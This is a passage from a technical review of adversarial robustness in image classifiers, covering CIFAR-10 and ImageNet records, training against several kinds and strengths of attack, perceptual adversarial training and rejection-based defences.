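A perfect score isn't a sensible target for the benchmark at this attack budget. The practical ceiling is perhaps 90%, so a network that scores 75% is about 15 points short of it. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid pictures from the test, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. However, all 727 invalid pictures come from that network's own failures, so removing them can only raise its score. Another network would fail on other pictures, and attacks on it would alter them differently. A fair benchmark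 would need to check validity separately for each network, or use an attack that preserves the true class.

Anyone can look at the examples and see that invalid pictures exist, but three people are too few to establish that the share is 7% rather than 5% or 10%, especially since all three belonged to the team running the study. The agreement between their 90% and the formula's 90% is also weaker support than it seems, because the first figure describes pictures made to fool a single network and the second describes networks that don't exist. The share of invalid pictures may even rise as networks improve, since Gaziv and co-workers found earlier that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones.

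It also doesn't follow that robust networks see as people do. For *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four classifiers matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be near 50%, because whenever two classifiers disagree, exactly one of them matches the person, but the similar scores show that none of the four was closer to people than the rest. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures weren't small alterations of photographs, so the experiment can't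 confirm or correct the 90% estimate.

### The CIFAR-10 record

Three later approaches have passed 73.71% under AutoAttack at the usual limit of 8/255.

Wu, Song and colleagues switched to vision transformers, which had done poorly in adversarial training on small datasets because they overfit. Training on generated images largely removed that problem. After 2,000 epochs, a medium-sized transformer reached 71.31% robust accuracy, slightly more than the 70.69% of a WideResNet with three times as many parameters. A larger transformer reached 72.17% after the same number of epochs and 74.97% after 10,000, when its clean accuracy was 95.76%. At the speed they report, the 10,000-epoch run took about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

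MeanSparse, the method of Amini and colleagues, needs no further training. It modifies a finished robust network just before each activation function, the simple non-linear step that follows a layer. A network's features come in channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern. The method works as follows:

1. Run the training set through the network and record each channel's mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ.
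2. Choose a number α. Whenever a feature lies within ασ of its channel's mean, replace it with the mean. Leave all other features alone.
3. Try several values of α and keep the one that gives the most robustness without reducing clean accuracy noticeably.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and α is 0.2. Every value between 0.1 and 0.3 becomes 0.2. An attacker who pushes a feature from 0.22 to 0.28 achieves nothing, while a strong response of 0.9 passes through unchanged. Amini and colleagues reason that values near the mean are too common to carry much information about the class, but that an attacker can still combine the small effects of changing many of them.

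MeanSparse raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 75.28%, and raised the record on CIFAR-100 from 42.67% to 44.78%. The replacement has a gradient of zero inside the band, so Amini and colleagues add it only after training. The zero gradient can also hide useful directions from an attacker, which is one reason to treat these gains with caution. AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients, but a gain of 1.6 points is small enough to need testing with attacks designed to work around the zero gradient.

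In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) process each image before it reaches the network, both in training and in use. They add random noise, then repeatedly apply a filter that smooths areas of similar colour but keeps edges sharp. Combined with adversarial training, this reached 74.32% under AutoAttack, using about 35% of the computation needed to train the 73.71% model. But random noise makes an attacker's gradients unreliable, and the figure fell to 73.00% under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise. Stalder and colleagues suspect that gradient masking by the filter explains some of the improvement in their other tests. The model would also be ineligible for the RobustBench leaderboard, which excludes models that use randomness.

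| Result | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025 | Vision transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Stalder and colleagues, 2026 | WideResNet with noise and filters | 90.12% | 74.32% (73.00% allowing for randomness) |

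Bunzel compared 98 CIFAR-10 models in July 2026, the newest of which dates from 2024. No later model appears to have passed 75.28%, so the record has probably stood for more than two years. The transformer scores within a third of a point of the record and loses about two points less clean accuracy, so it is arguably the better classifier.

### ImageNet

Robust accuracy has improved more on ImageNet, where the usual ℓ∞ limit is 4/255. Singh, Croce and Hein showed in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) that architectural details matter a good deal. Replacing the layer that cuts a picture into patches with a few convolutional layers, which scan the picture with small filters, made both transformers and newer convolutional networks markedly more robust. By the end of 2023, the best models reached just under 60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

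In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) then raised the figure to 71.0%, with 83.9% clean accuracy. They used their method, AdvXL, to train a billion-parameter vision transformer on ImageNet and DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion web images. At about the same time, MeanSparse reached 62.12% on ImageNet, a RobustBench record but well below AdvXL's result. Bunzel's ImageNet comparison doesn't include AdvXL, and no figure above 71.0% seems to have appeared since.

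Pictures from the web come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL trains on them using a text encoder from CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. The encoder, which stays fixed during training, turns each caption into a list of numbers. The image network learns to turn each picture into a list that is similar to its own caption's and different from those of the other captions in the batch. The attack alters the picture to spoil this match, and training teaches the network to match the altered picture with its caption. To classify ImageNet pictures, the network compares them with the encoded names of the classes.

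Training at full strength on so many images would have taken too much computation. Wang, Li and colleagues did most of the training on low-resolution images with attacks of one or two steps, then finished with a short period at full resolution with three-step attacks. In a test with a smaller transformer, halving the images' width and height during the long first stage cut computation by 75% and robust accuracy by only 2.0 points. The table gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack as they increased the scale.

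| Transformer | Training data besides ImageNet | Relative computation | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | None | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | None | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | ImageNet-21K (13 million pictures) | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large, trained longer | ImageNet-21K | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Huge, trained longer | ImageNet-21K | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
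| Large, trained longer | LAION-400M (400 million) | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge, trained longer | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With ImageNet alone, going from the large to the huge transformer more than tripled the computation but added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. With the larger ImageNet-21K, the same change added 2.2 points. More varied images helped even without longer training, adding 1.4 points for the large transformer. As on CIFAR-10, network size and data have to increase together.

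The final model took about twelve times the computation of the previous best and gained 11.4 points. Wang, Li and colleagues say training at this scale takes thousands of chip-days, and estimate that their shortcuts cut the computation by a factor of about twenty. The gain is much larger than the CIFAR-10 formula would predict for that increase in computation, perhaps because the web supplies real pictures that ImageNet lacks, while a CIFAR-10 generator can only rework its training images.

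Extra data alone does much less for robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models, most of them without adversarial training, under attacks that don't use the model's gradients. Ten times as much training data was associated with a 3.2% lower attack success rate on average, and ten times as many parameters with a 13.4% lower one.

Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign of gains levelling off in their largest runs. But nobody has established the highest robust accuracy possible on ImageNet, because the share of attacked images that no longer match their labels is still unknown.

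## Can one model resist several kinds and strengths of attack?

Each record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet applies to one norm and one budget. An attacker who uses another norm can make a different set of changes. On a CIFAR-10 picture of 3,072 values, the usual ℓ2 budget can move a single value about 16 times as far as the usual ℓ∞ budget, but changing every value by the full ℓ∞ budget produces an ℓ2 norm more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The difference is even greater with the usual ℓ1 budget of 12. It allows an attacker to turn 12 values from fully dark to fully bright, but moves each value by just one brightness level if spread evenly. The full ℓ∞ change has an ℓ1 norm of 96.

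None of these three sets contains another. Within a single norm, though, the set for a larger budget contains the set for a smaller one, so if no ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 can fool a network on a given picture, no ℓ∞ change of up to 4/255 can either. Resisting several kinds of attack is therefore a separate problem from resisting several strengths.

### Robustness to other kinds of attack

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against 32 attacks, covering five types at six or seven strengths each. Besides attacks bounded by the three norms, they used one that alters the numbers JPEG compression stores and an elastic attack, which warps the image by shifting its pixels smoothly. They aimed each attack at a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing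 any mistake at all.

Robustness to elastic attacks transferred worst. Training against the stronger elastic attacks generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against all other types. ℓ2 training transferred better than ℓ∞ training, with slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks but higher accuracy against everything else. Kang and colleagues warned against comparing attack types at a single strength. When they deliberately chose mismatched ranges, the ℓ1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results.

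*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) reports how well CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on one type of attack resist others. A ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 50.7% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 57.3% against ℓ2 attacks, but only 16.0% against ℓ1 attacks. One trained on ℓ2 attacks kept 28.3% against ℓ∞, 61.6% against ℓ2 and 46.6% against ℓ1. One trained on the ℓ1 version of PGD kept 69.1% against that same attack, but only 7.9% once Maini and colleagues added ℓ1 attacks that don't use gradients.

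### Robustness at other strengths

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained five CIFAR-10 networks, each at a different ℓ∞ budget, and tested each network at all five. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under 20 steps of PGD.

| Training budget | Tested at 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undefended) | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
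| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

Each network outperforms the others when tested at the budget it was trained on, except at 4/255, where the network trained at 8/255 leads by 0.2 points.

Underestimating the attack strength during training hurts accuracy more than overestimating it. A network trained at 8/255 and attacked at 1/255 scores 6.5 points lower than one trained at 1/255, while a network trained at 1/255 and attacked at 8/255 scores 22.6 points lower than one trained at 8/255. The larger budget includes every perturbation allowed by the smaller one, so the 6.5-point loss is essentially the familiar drop in ordinary accuracy. At small budgets, the network trained at 8/255 fails mostly on pictures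 it gets wrong without any attack.

Keeping all five networks and combining their answers doesn't solve the problem. Hou and Liu's ensemble scored 94.46% on clean pictures but only 20.13% under attack at 8/255, less than half what its most robust member scored alone.

### When one kind of robustness excludes another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that two kinds of robustness can be incompatible. They used the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues. In the version described earlier, one strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time, while each of 10,000 weak features leans towards the label by only 0.03. Two attackers can each destroy half of this information:

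- An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the lean of every weak feature but can barely move the strong one.
- An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, which uses the whole budget. Reversing the weak features would cost 10,000 × 0.06 = 600.

A positive example after the ℓ∞ attack is statistically identical to a negative example after the ℓ1 attack. In both, the strong feature behaves as in positive examples and the weak features behave as in negative ones. A classifier therefore gets one kind wrong as often as it gets the other right, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%. Always answering "positive" gets 50% on each, and no classifier has a better average.

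Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly as strong conflict between robustness to ℓ∞ changes and robustness to small rotations or shifts of the picture. A shift can hide the strong feature by moving it to a position where the classifier expects a weak one. They did not claim that these results hold for photographs, whose features don't divide so neatly, and they also measured how much robustness networks lose when trained against several attacks.

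### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

They tried two schemes, both of which run every attack on every training picture. The "max" scheme trains only on whichever altered picture has the highest loss:

min over θ of E [ max over attacks k of L(θ, x + δₖ, y) ]

The "avg" scheme trains on all of the altered pictures and averages their losses:

min over θ of E [ (1/n) · Σₖ L(θ, x + δₖ, y) ]

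Here δₖ is the change that attack k finds and n is the number of attacks. The max scheme assumes an attacker who picks the most harmful attack for each picture. The corresponding measure is union accuracy, the share of pictures the model classifies correctly under every attack in the set. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used wide ResNets with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2,000/255 (about 7.8), both smaller than usual.

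| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

A network that matched both specialists could reach a union accuracy of 66.2%, the lower of their two scores. The max scheme fell 5.1 points short. Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so a large network can resist both attacks on pictures it has seen. The conflict appears on new pictures, which suggests that part of the shortfall comes from poor generalisation rather than a strict incompatibility.

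Joint training clearly helped in this work, raising union accuracy to 61.1%, compared with 16.4% for the ℓ∞ specialist and 53.1% for the ℓ1 specialist. It sacrifices some robustness to each attack, and computing time grows with the number of attacks. The 2021 survey by Bai and colleagues cites this work for the statement that simply combining norms in adversarial training "proves to be useless", which the results don't support.

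The MNIST results come closest to supporting the survey's conclusion. Separate networks withstood attacks in their own norm on at least 71.8% of digits, but the network trained with the max scheme withstood attacks in all three norms on only 52.4%. Tramèr and Boneh traced part of this gap to gradient masking. The network's first layer learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3, which blocks ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 on a black background. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a few pixels past that threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so PGD has no information about which pixels to change. The attacks used in training therefore failed and the loss looked low, while gradient-free attacks still succeeded.

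An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, for example by using half of each budget. Against a linear classifier, mixing ℓp attacks is no more effective than using the better one alone. The CIFAR-10 network came fairly close to this, with accuracy falling from 61.1% to 58.0% when the attacker could mix ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes. Mixing ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts did more damage, lowering the accuracy of a network trained on both from 65.7% to 56.0%, so resisting each attack separately is not enough in that case.

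### Better and cheaper joint training

The max scheme runs each attack separately, so none of them can use the others' kinds of step. Maini and colleagues merged them into one attack, multi steepest descent, which chooses again at every step:

1. From the current altered picture, compute the gradient once.
2. Try an ℓ∞ step (every value by the same amount), an ℓ2 step (along the gradient) and an ℓ1 step (only a few values with the largest gradients). Bring each result back within its own budget.
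3. Keep the result with the highest loss and repeat, 50 times on CIFAR-10.

This method gave a ResNet-18 a union accuracy of 47.0% with budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12, compared with 40.6% for avg and 34.9% for max. The lead was smaller with Tramèr and Boneh's budgets, at 63.2% against 61.1% for max. The method was also easier to tune. On MNIST, about 40% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried for it gave more than 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the settings for max exceeded 40%.

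Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models*, reduced the computation in two ways. They started from a network that was already robust in one norm and trained on only the two extreme norms, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. They left out ℓ2 because, at the usual budgets, a linear classifier that resists ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes also resists ℓ2 changes. If it resists two changes, it also resists any blend of them, because its score under the blend lies between its scores under the two. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ sets by themselves contain every ℓ2 change only up to a length of about 0.22, but their blends contain every ℓ2 change up to about 0.61, which covers the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Networks are only roughly linear over short distances, so for them this is a rule of thumb.

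Their method, E-AT, uses one norm for each batch, more often the norm the network is currently weaker against. The table shows how three more epochs of training changed a ResNet-18 already trained on ℓ∞ attacks.

| Further training | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | – |
| Random norm for each batch | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
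| Avg | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| Max | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| Multi steepest descent | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

Three epochs raised union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2% and lowered ℓ∞ robustness by 3.8 points. E-AT never trained on ℓ2 attacks, yet it resisted them about as well as the methods that did, as expected from the geometry. The 12-point gap between multi steepest descent and max shrank to 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from the difficulty of training with max from scratch. The same method gave a much larger CIFAR-10 network a union accuracy above 51%, and a single epoch produced the first ImageNet model robust in several norms.

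### Choosing which attack to train on

With many attacks, running all of them on every picture becomes too expensive. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, used 21: the three norms, one based on a model of human perception, and 17 others such as snow, fog, blur and elastic deformation. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. Each attack gets a score with three parts:

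- **Its own progress.** The score rises if the loss under this attack has been falling over its recent uses.
- **Its effect on the others.** When the loss under another attack changes between two uses, the method divides the credit or blame among the attacks used in between, in proportion to how often each appeared.
- **A bonus for neglect**, √(2 log N / Nᵥ), where N is the total number of choices so far and Nᵥ is how often this attack was chosen. After 1,000 choices, an attack with 10 uses gets a bonus of 1.18 and one with 100 uses gets 0.37.

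The method then draws the next attack at random, with higher-scoring attacks more likely to be chosen. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy had risen from 33.51% to 51.79%. PCGrad computes the gradients for all 21 attacks at each step and removes the parts that conflict. It reached 52.07% but took about 20 times as long.

Nearly all of that saving comes from using one attack at a time. Choosing attacks at random took the same time and reached 51.41%, so the bandit added less than half a point, about as much as results varied between runs. The bandit helped more on SVHN, where it scored 57.76% against 55.91% for random choice. These figures are weighted averages over attacks, so an attacker who could pick the most harmful of the 21 for each picture would do more damage.

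A 2025 workshop version, *Generalizing Robustness from ℓp to Unforeseen Attack via Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, presents the method as a way to cope with "unforeseen attacks". The original network wasn't trained on these attacks, but the further training includes them, so this doesn't test robustness to attacks left out of training entirely.

Before designing the method, Wang and colleagues measured how the attacks interfere by further training a robust network on one attack at a time. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most other attacks, but training on most other attacks reduced robustness to norm-bounded ones. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' results on elastic attacks.

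In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) found an especially sharp conflict between resisting ℓ∞ attacks and resisting ACE, an attack that changes a picture's colours as a whole. On CIFAR-100, a joint-training method called RAMP kept 25.5% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks but only 2.9% against ACE. Another, MNG, kept 4.7% against ℓ∞ attacks and 30.3% against ACE.

They explain this using the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. To resist small pixel changes, the network needs a short gradient, and to resist colour changes, it needs one with no part in any colour direction. But it must still respond to whatever separates the classes. Suppose that is a direction of length 1, with a colour part of 0.6 and a non-colour part of 0.8. A gradient of length 1 along this direction gives the required response, but a gradient with no colour part needs a length of 1/0.8 = 1.25 to give the same response.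 Ignoring colour therefore makes the network about 25% more sensitive to small ℓ2 changes.

Xie and colleagues avoid some of this conflict by handling different attacks in different parts of the network. Pixel noise mainly affects a picture's fine detail, while colour shifts mainly affect its broad areas, so a small classifier can guess the kind of attack and send the picture to the matching part. This scored 13.6% against ℓ∞ attacks and 37.4% against colour changes. The balance is better, but training on ℓ∞ attacks alone gives about twice the ℓ∞ robustness.

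### A network that takes the budget as an input

Hou and Liu applied a similar idea to strength. Their threat conditional network shares almost all of its weights across budgets. A small added network converts the budget, ε, into a scale and a shift for each channel of features:

adjusted features = (1 + Γ(ε)) · features + B(ε)

This adds 4.6% to the number of weights in a ResNet-18. During training, the method draws the attack's budget at random, with extra probability on zero, and gives the network the same budget as an input. The table compares the result on CIFAR-10 with the best of the five specialists at each test budget.

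| Test budget | Best specialist, PGD | Conditional network, PGD | Best specialist, AutoAttack | Conditional network, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 86.80% | 87.46% | 83.65% | 84.25% |
| 2/255 | 79.28% | 80.49% | 75.03% | 73.92% |
| 4/255 | 65.71% | 66.36% | 56.97% | 54.66% |
| 8/255 | 43.10% | 45.16% | 31.29% | 25.28% |

Under PGD, the paper's default test, one network beats all the specialists at every budget above zero. It scores 93.85% on clean images, against 95.09% for the undefended network. Hou and Liu write that it also matches or surpasses the specialists under AutoAttack, but their figures show it doing worse at every budget above 1/255. With a larger network, the deficit at 8/255 grows to 13 points (24.47% against 37.51%). The specialists aren't a demanding standard either, since a ResNet-18 in the experiments of Dong, Xu and colleagues kept 41.84% under AutoAttack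 even after overfitting.

These results also assume that the network receives the attack's strength, or budget, as an input, but a real attacker won't disclose it. If this input stays at zero while the attacker uses 8/255, accuracy under PGD falls to 11.68%. The safe choice is to fix the input at 8/255, which lowers clean accuracy to 87.44%. That is still 3.4 points above the specialist trained at 8/255, and the fixed setting also beats that specialist under PGD at every other budget. The training method may therefore be useful even when the budget is unknown, although Hou and Liu don't report AutoAttack results for the fixed setting. They leave estimating an unknown budget to future work.

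The approach also did poorly on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. The larger conditional network roughly matched the best specialists at 1/255 and 2/255 but fell behind as attacks grew stronger. At 8/255, its accuracy under PGD was 21.82%, compared with 39.61% for the specialist.

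## Can a model resist kinds of attack it was not trained on?

Joint training prepares a network only for attacks the trainer already knows, but an attacker can use one that nobody considered during training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

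Researchers use the term "unforeseen attack" in two ways. For Kang and colleagues, it means any attack that the defence's designer didn't know about and that leaves the true class unchanged. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) uses a stricter definition, in which the attacker can make every change the network was trained on, as well as others.

### Small warps and colour changes

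Some changes that people barely notice are very large when measured by an ℓp norm. The StAdv attack warps a picture by moving its pixels slightly. Where black meets white, a shift of one pixel changes some values from 0 to 255, which is about 32 times the usual ℓ∞ limit, yet the picture looks almost the same. The ReColorAdv attack changes the picture's colours.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested how well CIFAR-10 networks trained against one kind of attack resist other kinds. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 1, which is twice the usual ℓ2 budget. The last column gives the share of images that each network classified correctly under all four attacks.

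| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warps | Colours | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Warps | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Colours | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| All four, worst for each picture | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
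| Perceptual, own features | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

The network trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 54.5% accuracy against colour changes but only 4.8% against warps. The network trained on warps had almost no resistance to ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks. Robustness can therefore carry over to a new kind of attack, but not reliably.

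### Training on a measure of visual distance

The last two rows of the table come from perceptual adversarial training, or PAT. Its threat model aims to include every change that a person wouldn't notice. No formula describes human vision exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues measured visual distance with LPIPS, which compares how a neural network responds to two pictures:

1. Pass both pictures through the network and record the features at every layer.
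2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of features to length 1. The features (3, 4) become (0.6, 0.8).
3. Divide by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the results into one long list, φ(x), for each picture. The distance is the Euclidean length of the difference between the two lists.

Suppose the features at one position change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). After scaling, the two differ by 0.28. A layer with 16 positions then adds 0.07 to the distance if only this position changes, and 0.28 if every position changes in the same way.

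PAT keeps the usual objective but replaces the norm with this distance:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The set of allowed pictures now has a complicated shape, which makes it hard to project a picture back into it. The main attack therefore subtracts a penalty when a picture goes too far:

maximise L(x′, y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

During testing, the attack adjusts λ until it finds an adversarial image within the limit. Training uses a faster version that skips this search and sometimes exceeds the limit slightly. The features can come from the network being trained or from a separate one, such as AlexNet, an early image classifier.

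To test whether LPIPS matches human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an altered picture for one second each and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack. An attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. Attacks that were about equally visible had similar LPIPS distances but very different ℓp distances. A single LPIPS limit can therefore cover many kinds of attack, while an ℓ∞ limit large enough to include warps would make training impractical.

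PAT with AlexNet features withstood all four attacks on 27.8% of pictures without training on any of them. A model trained on all four withstood them on 21.4% and took about four times as long to train. Against warps, PAT scored 64.5%, compared with 53.9% for the model trained specifically against warps. However, PAT's accuracy on clean pictures was only 71.6%, and it was much less robust to ℓ∞ attacks than a model trained on them. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, PAT withstood five kinds of attack on 32.5% of pictures, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training.

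These attacks were new to the network, but they fell largely within the set of changes that PAT trains against. Nearly every ImageNet picture that was vulnerable to ℓ2 changes or warps was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. PAT thus succeeds mostly because its threat model is broader, and the results don't show that robustness extends to changes outside that model, such as a visible sticker that leaves the true class unchanged. Robustness is low even within the threat model. The full perceptual attack left the best CIFAR-10 network with 9.8% accuracy and the best ImageNet network with 2.4%.

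### Rejecting uncertain inputs

A network could also decline to answer when it is unsure. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that standard adversarial training generalises badly because it trains the network to be highly confident on every attacked picture. It does not constrain the network's behaviour just outside the training budget, where the network often remains confident but gives the wrong class. Their method, CCAT, trains the network to become less confident as the attack changes the picture more, in the hope that confidence will stay low for changes larger than those used in training.

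The training attack looks for the change that gives some wrong class the highest probability. CCAT then trains on the altered picture with a blend of the correct label and equal probabilities for all K classes:

target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class)

λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞ / ε)^10

With ten classes, the correct class has a target probability of 100% on the original picture, 41% at a tenth of the budget, and about 10%, practically a uniform guess, from half the budget onward. Half of each batch is unaltered pictures with their ordinary labels. In use, the network rejects any input whose highest class probability is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the network rejects at most 1% of the unaltered pictures it would have classified correctly.

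Rejection changes what robust error means. In the usual definition, an attack succeeds if it changes the answer. With rejection, the altered picture must also pass the threshold:

robust error = (pictures with an altered version that passes and gets a wrong answer) / (pictures with any version that passes)

The table gives robust error on CIFAR-10, so lower is better. A picture counts as robust if the network classifies it correctly and rejects every harmful version of it. "Any version" includes the original. Both networks could reject inputs and trained only on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.03, with half of each batch unaltered.

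| Attack | Standard adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1, 24 | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| Up to 10 pixels, any change | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Border 3 pixels wide, any change | 78.7% | 66.1% |

CCAT did somewhat worse on the attack used in training but much better on attacks in the other norms. After rejection, it also had a lower error on unaltered pictures, 6.7% against 15.5%. Stutz and colleagues tested it thoroughly, using seven attacks with up to 50 random restarts each.

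Three years later, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, found many more errors with a stronger attack that searched for confident mistakes using several step sizes. The attack lowered CCAT's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with rejection allowed, from 43.7% to 27.7% at the training budget of 8/255. At twice that budget, accuracy fell from 38.2% to 8.8%, below the 10.8% of a standard adversarially trained network that couldn't reject anything. On SVHN, accuracy at the larger budget fell from 62.3% to 9.1%. Chen and colleagues tested only ℓ∞ attacks, so we don't know whether CCAT's advantage in the other norms would survive a similar test, though the ℓ∞ results are reason enough to doubt it.

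Rejecting an input can also do harm, because an attacker who can't make a network give a wrong answer can still stop it from answering. If a self-driving car's network rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, the car may need a person to take over. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted it as an error when a network rejected a very slightly changed picture. By this measure CCAT failed on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, even when rejections counted as errors only for changes smaller than one brightness level.

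Their own method starts from a standard robust network and rejects an input if a short PGD attack of about 1.4 brightness levels changes the predicted class. With a TRADES network, this raised robust accuracy from 48.7% to 57.1% at 8/255. At 16/255, twice the training budget, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 21.9%, but most attacks still succeeded. The method also rejected 9.6% of unaltered images.

There is a theoretical reason to expect only modest gains. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that any network that is robust with rejection at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust without rejection at ε/2. Suppose an attacker has moved a picture by at most ε/2:

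1. If the first network accepts the altered picture, use its answer.
2. If it rejects the picture, search everything within ε/2 of the altered picture for an input that it accepts, and use the answer for that input.
3. The search always succeeds, because the original picture lies within that distance and the network accepts it.
4. Whatever input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, where every accepted input gets the right answer.

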